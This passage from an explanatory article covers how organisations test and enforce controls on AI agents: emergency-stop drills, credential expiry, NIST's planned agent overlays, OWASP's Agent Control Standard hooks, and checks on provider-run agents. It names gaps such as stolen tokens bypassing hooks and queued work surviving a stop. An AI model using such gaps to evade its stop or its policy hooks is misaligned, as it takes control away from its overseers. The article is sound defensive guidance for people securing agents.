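| The agent's last new step | Within 1 minute of the decision |
| The last call that any receiving system accepts | Within 5 minutes |
| The delegated job and the queued payment | Neither runs during the next 24 hours |
| The agent after someone restarts its server | It gets no new credentials |
| Repetition | The team passes three drills out of three, including one at night |

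The evidence should include the alert, the time of the decision and the logs of every receiving system. The tester also needs to check that the systems' clocks agree, because a clock running four minutes slow could make a failure look like a pass. After five minutes, the tester tries the agent's old tokens, since a lack of calls in the logs might only mean that nobody tried to make one.

### The case for general wording

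Vague wording in general guidance is partly justified because companies use agents for very different work, the technology changes quickly, and fixed thresholds can encourage companies to meet the number while neglecting its purpose.

The agencies have a good defence for letting each company decide how long credentials last. Their readers include critical infrastructure operators as well as ordinary businesses. A credential that expires after five minutes is reasonable for a payment but might interrupt a three-hour backup, and a limit long enough for the backup would be too long for the payment.

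It is a weaker reason for not requiring a number at all, because the agencies could ask every company to set its own maximum lifetime for each type of credential, record the reason and show that receiving systems refuse the credential afterwards. The same requirement would work for credentials used for payments and for backups. The agencies could also let companies classify most actions themselves but list a few that always count as high impact, such as payments to new accounts.

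Technological change is a good reason to avoid requirements that name a product or protocol version, but it is less of a problem for requirements that describe a result. For example, "The payment system refuses an expired credential" would still make sense if the company replaced its agent, model and connectors. Such a requirement would not help with a new kind of attack that nobody had thought to test for, so companies still need general advice to look for new attacks.

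The worry about box-ticking is justified, because a company could set a maximum credential lifetime of ten years, meet it and pass the audit. Its staff might also prepare for the 50 requests in the connector test and ignore a tool that the test leaves out. But vague wording is even easier to satisfy on paper, because the company can argue that a ten-year credential is as short as possible. Box-ticking would be harder if some test cases were secret and changed each time, and if someone outside the team approved the thresholds.

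A more practical objection is that precise tests take time. If each of the three tests takes three hours and a company runs them four times a year on ten agents, the tests take 360 hours a year, or about nine working weeks. A small company could reduce this by testing its payment agent four times a year and an agent that formats meeting notes only when something changes.

General wording is also appropriate where a decision needs judgement. For example, a hospital cannot use a pass mark to decide whether an agent should help write discharge letters. Two well-informed managers could see the same evidence and decide differently, so a checklist can reasonably require only that they record their reasons.

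### NIST's control overlays

NIST is working on more exact requirements. Its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has blanks, called parameters, for details such as how often an organisation must do something. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that a control overlay, which adapts the catalogue to a particular use, can fill in these parameters, modify controls and add guidance. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls and guidance.

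NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, proposes one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026, when it changed the project's name to comply with the executive order on terminology. The newest draft there is a January outline for predictive AI, which covers uses such as forecasting machine failures and screening job applicants.

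In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to release the agent volume last and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. It hoped to publish full drafts of the introduction and the predictive AI volume by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, but the project's page lists neither draft.

The outline gives 11 example controls. All 11 have added explanation, but only one, on vulnerability scanning, has a proposed value for a blank. NIST suggests scanning at deployment, after "significant" changes, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". Auditors could agree on whether a scan took place at deployment, but they might disagree about which changes were significant, and they would need the company's own interval to check the regular scans.

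The wording on identity is looser. NIST writes that organisations "consider assigning unique, non-shared identities" to several parts of a predictive AI system. A company could consider this, decide against it and still have done what the sentence describes.

NIST calls the outline incomplete and asks readers to comment on its level of detail, so the agent volume may be more specific. The volume's planned format has a field for recommended values, which could include a maximum credential lifetime or a time limit for stopping an agent. If NIST lets each company choose those values, auditors will be able to check whether a company follows its own rules, but not whether the rules are strict enough.

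In the overlays, NIST also assumes that a company already has SP 800-53's set of controls for moderate-impact systems in place. A small business without those controls can't treat an overlay as a complete list. The overlays are voluntary, and organisations can use "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. A supplier that says it follows the overlays should therefore say which controls it adopted and what values it chose.

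### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

OWASP's project instead tries to standardise how software enforces a company's rules. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent products should provide hooks, which are points where another program can inspect the agent's next step and apply a policy to it. For example, if the complaints agent is about to email a stranger, a hook lets the company's policy software block the message. OWASP wants one set of rules to work across different products.

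The Agent Control Standard is at an early stage, and a copy of its README on GitHub lists version 0.1 as a public preview. That version covers the exchange between an agent and the "guardian agent" that supervises it, formats for recording events, and a list of the agent's components that updates as they change. Sample software comes later in the roadmap, followed by extensions that would let MCP itself deny or modify an action. The launch announcement on Business Wire describes the specification as open source and not controlled by any single company.

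A common set of hooks could make some vague requirements easier to check. An auditor could run the same forbidden email through two products and compare the results and the records. But OWASP leaves the rules to the company, which must still decide whether a changed bank account is high impact and how long a credential should last. Hooks also can't stop a thief who steals a token and calls the customer database directly, because the agent takes no step for them to inspect.

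"Supports ACS" is a vague claim because a product can implement only a small mandatory core, according to Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*. Observability, the live list of components and the tracking of where data came from are optional layers. Pillar helped develop the standard and sells software in this area. A buyer that needs full records should ask for each layer by name and test it.

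The buyer should also ask which ACS the supplier means, since Microsoft uses the same initials for its separate Agent Control Specification. That specification uses a portable file to define where, when and how software applies a policy.

### When the provider runs the control

A company that runs its own agent can carry out all three tests. If a provider runs the agent, the company can see only part of the result and has to ask the provider for the rest.

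| Test | What the customer can check | What the provider has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Connector scope | Whether the customer's own database refuses forbidden requests | Whether another agent or customer on the platform can use the stored credential |
| Outbound limits | Whether invented data reaches a server that the customer controls | Which destinations the platform permits, and which attempts it refused |
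| Emergency stop | When the customer's systems accepted the last call | Whether delegated and queued work on the platform has ended |

The provider therefore has to run the missing part of each test, or let an independent auditor run it, and give the customer the results. The customer needs the procedure, the date, the version tested, the pass mark and any failures, not just a certificate that the platform is "secure". OpenAI suggests asking outside suppliers for threat models and past security audits when first taking on their services. This is the best time to ask, because the customer can still choose another supplier.

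The customer should put these demands in the contract, including how soon the provider must repeat a test after a major change. Until the evidence arrives, the customer should mark the item as unverified rather than passed or failed, because the provider's promise doesn't show whether the requirement is met.

If the provider refuses, the customer can still set limits in the systems it controls. For example, it can't see whether a stopped invoice agent has left a payment waiting on the provider's platform, but it can block the agent's identity in its own payment system and test the block by trying to make a payment with the agent's old credential.
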